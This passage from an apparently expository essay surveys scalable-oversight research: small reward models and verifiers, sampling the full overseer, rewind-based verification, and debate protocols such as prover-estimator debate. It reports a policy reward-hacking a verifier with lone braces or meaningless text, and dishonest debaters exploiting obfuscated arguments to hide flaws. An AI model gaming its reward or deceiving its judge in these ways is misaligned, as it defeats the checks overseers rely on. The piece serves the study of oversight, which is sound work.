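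A small network can nevertheless learn much of an overseer's judgment. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined the scores of many verifiers and distilled them into a network with 400 million weights. The network kept 98.2% of the combined system's performance with a small fraction of the compute. But it only judged existing answers, and no policy was trained against it.

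In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a verifier with 1.5 billion weights on GPT-4o's judgments of mathematical answers, then used it to reward a policy. The policy learned to write a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. The verifier accepted these answers, and training collapsed. A network of this size can surely represent the rule that a lone brace is not a correct answer, so the likely cause is missing training examples rather than the network's fixed size.

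In another experiment, larger verifiers brought diminishing returns. *LongR* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model to reason about long texts, using verifiers of different sizes to help compute the reward. Increasing the verifier from 1.7 to 4 billion weights raised the model's score from 34.6 to 36.2, but increasing it to 32 billion raised the score only to 36.8.

A reward model also doesn't have to agree with the overseer about everything. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that errors about the best answers do by far the most damage, and that ranking roughly the top 40% correctly can be nearly enough. So a reward model could devote little capacity to telling bad answers from terrible ones without hurting the policy much. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise found that accuracy measures predict the policy's results better when they account for which errors do harm.

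The best answers change during training because the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the usual method may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the reward model learned from the original model's answers. To correct this, the paper gives more weight to examples that resemble the current policy's answers. This would also focus a small reward model's limited capacity on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Developers can also retrain on fresh verdicts, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that doing so repeatedly only slows the problem and brings smaller gains each time.

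Another option is to keep some of the decomposition inside the reward model. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to check answers in several steps. When choosing among 128 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, it was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reasoning model of the same size. Each verdict takes more computation, but a reward model runs mainly during training, so users wouldn't have to wait for it.

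### Running the full overseer on a sample

Developers could use a reward model that takes few resources to run for most answers and the full overseer for a few. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a limited amount of resource-intensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures. If a system gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 questions, checking 1,000 random answers has about a 1% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000 checks.

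The sample could also correct the reward. Let c be the reward model's score, v the overseer's score and q the share of answers the overseer checks. If an unchecked answer gets a reward of c and a checked one gets c + (v − c) / q, the average reward for an answer is exactly v. Suppose the reward model gives a lone brace a score of 1, the overseer gives it 0, and one answer in a hundred is checked. Of every hundred braces, the 99 unchecked ones get 1 each and the checked one gets −99, so the average reward is 0.

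This removes the reward model's bias without making the model larger. However, it makes the reward very uneven, so the policy needs many more answers to learn. The correction also comes too late if a trick does serious harm the first time the policy uses it.

A judge can also sample the steps behind a single answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) studies computations that rely on many judgments by a person or another outside source. It assumes that the result stays the same if up to a certain share of those judgments change. The model that did the computation commits to all the judgments it used and proves that its answer follows from them. If the answer is wrong, more than that share of the judgments must be false. With a share of 5%, checking 60 judgments at random would then find at least one false one more than 95% of the time.

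The verifier resets the model to an earlier state before each new question so that the model can't adapt its answers to the checks. Developers can do this with any model they run on their own machines, as long as it can't store notes elsewhere. In a test that used a handwritten-digit classifier as the outside source, the verifier needed about 76 judgments, even for a computation that used 67 million. The method doesn't assume that any model is honest.

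A comparison of transit designs might be robust if it adds up thousands of small judgments about stops and timetables, but not if everything depends on whether one tunnel will flood, because a single false judgment could then change the verdict.

### Making the policy supply the evidence

In a debate, a second model looks for the mistake, so the judge doesn't have to rely on chance. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, one model writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the steps have definite answers, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the work is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge has to read. For a computation with a billion simple yes/no operations, the judge needs only 33 bits, 30 to identify the disputed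 operation and three to check it.

This could greatly reduce what a reward model has to represent. To judge a transit plan directly, it would need to reproduce the whole tree's verdict, but to judge a debate, it might only have to check whether line 412 uses the right wage for tunnel engineers. It could still get that line wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that reward models standing in for people are likely to be flawed, and leave open whether their results can extend to judges that get some questions wrong.

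The second model also has to find the mistake, and if it is another copy of X, it has the same cap. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen in debates between people as well as in theory. The 2023 protocol avoids it by requiring a complete argument that a person could check in full. That excludes answers X can get right but can't explain, such as which tunnels will leak.

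*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for debaters of similar ability to handle bad arguments whose flaws neither can locate. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If neither model can locate the flaw in a bad argument, the estimator can give the subclaims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any particular probability is wrong. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average with computation comparable to the prover's, so the overseer doesn't have to be much stronger than the model it checks.

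The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose a plan works only if 100 independent claims are all true. The plan has about a 90% chance of working if each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, but only about a 37% chance if each has a 99% chance. An estimator that can't tell 99% from 99.9% has no good reason to accept the plan, even if every claim is true. To win, the prover would have to find an argument that is less sensitive to small errors, such as one for a design that still works if a few of the claims are false.
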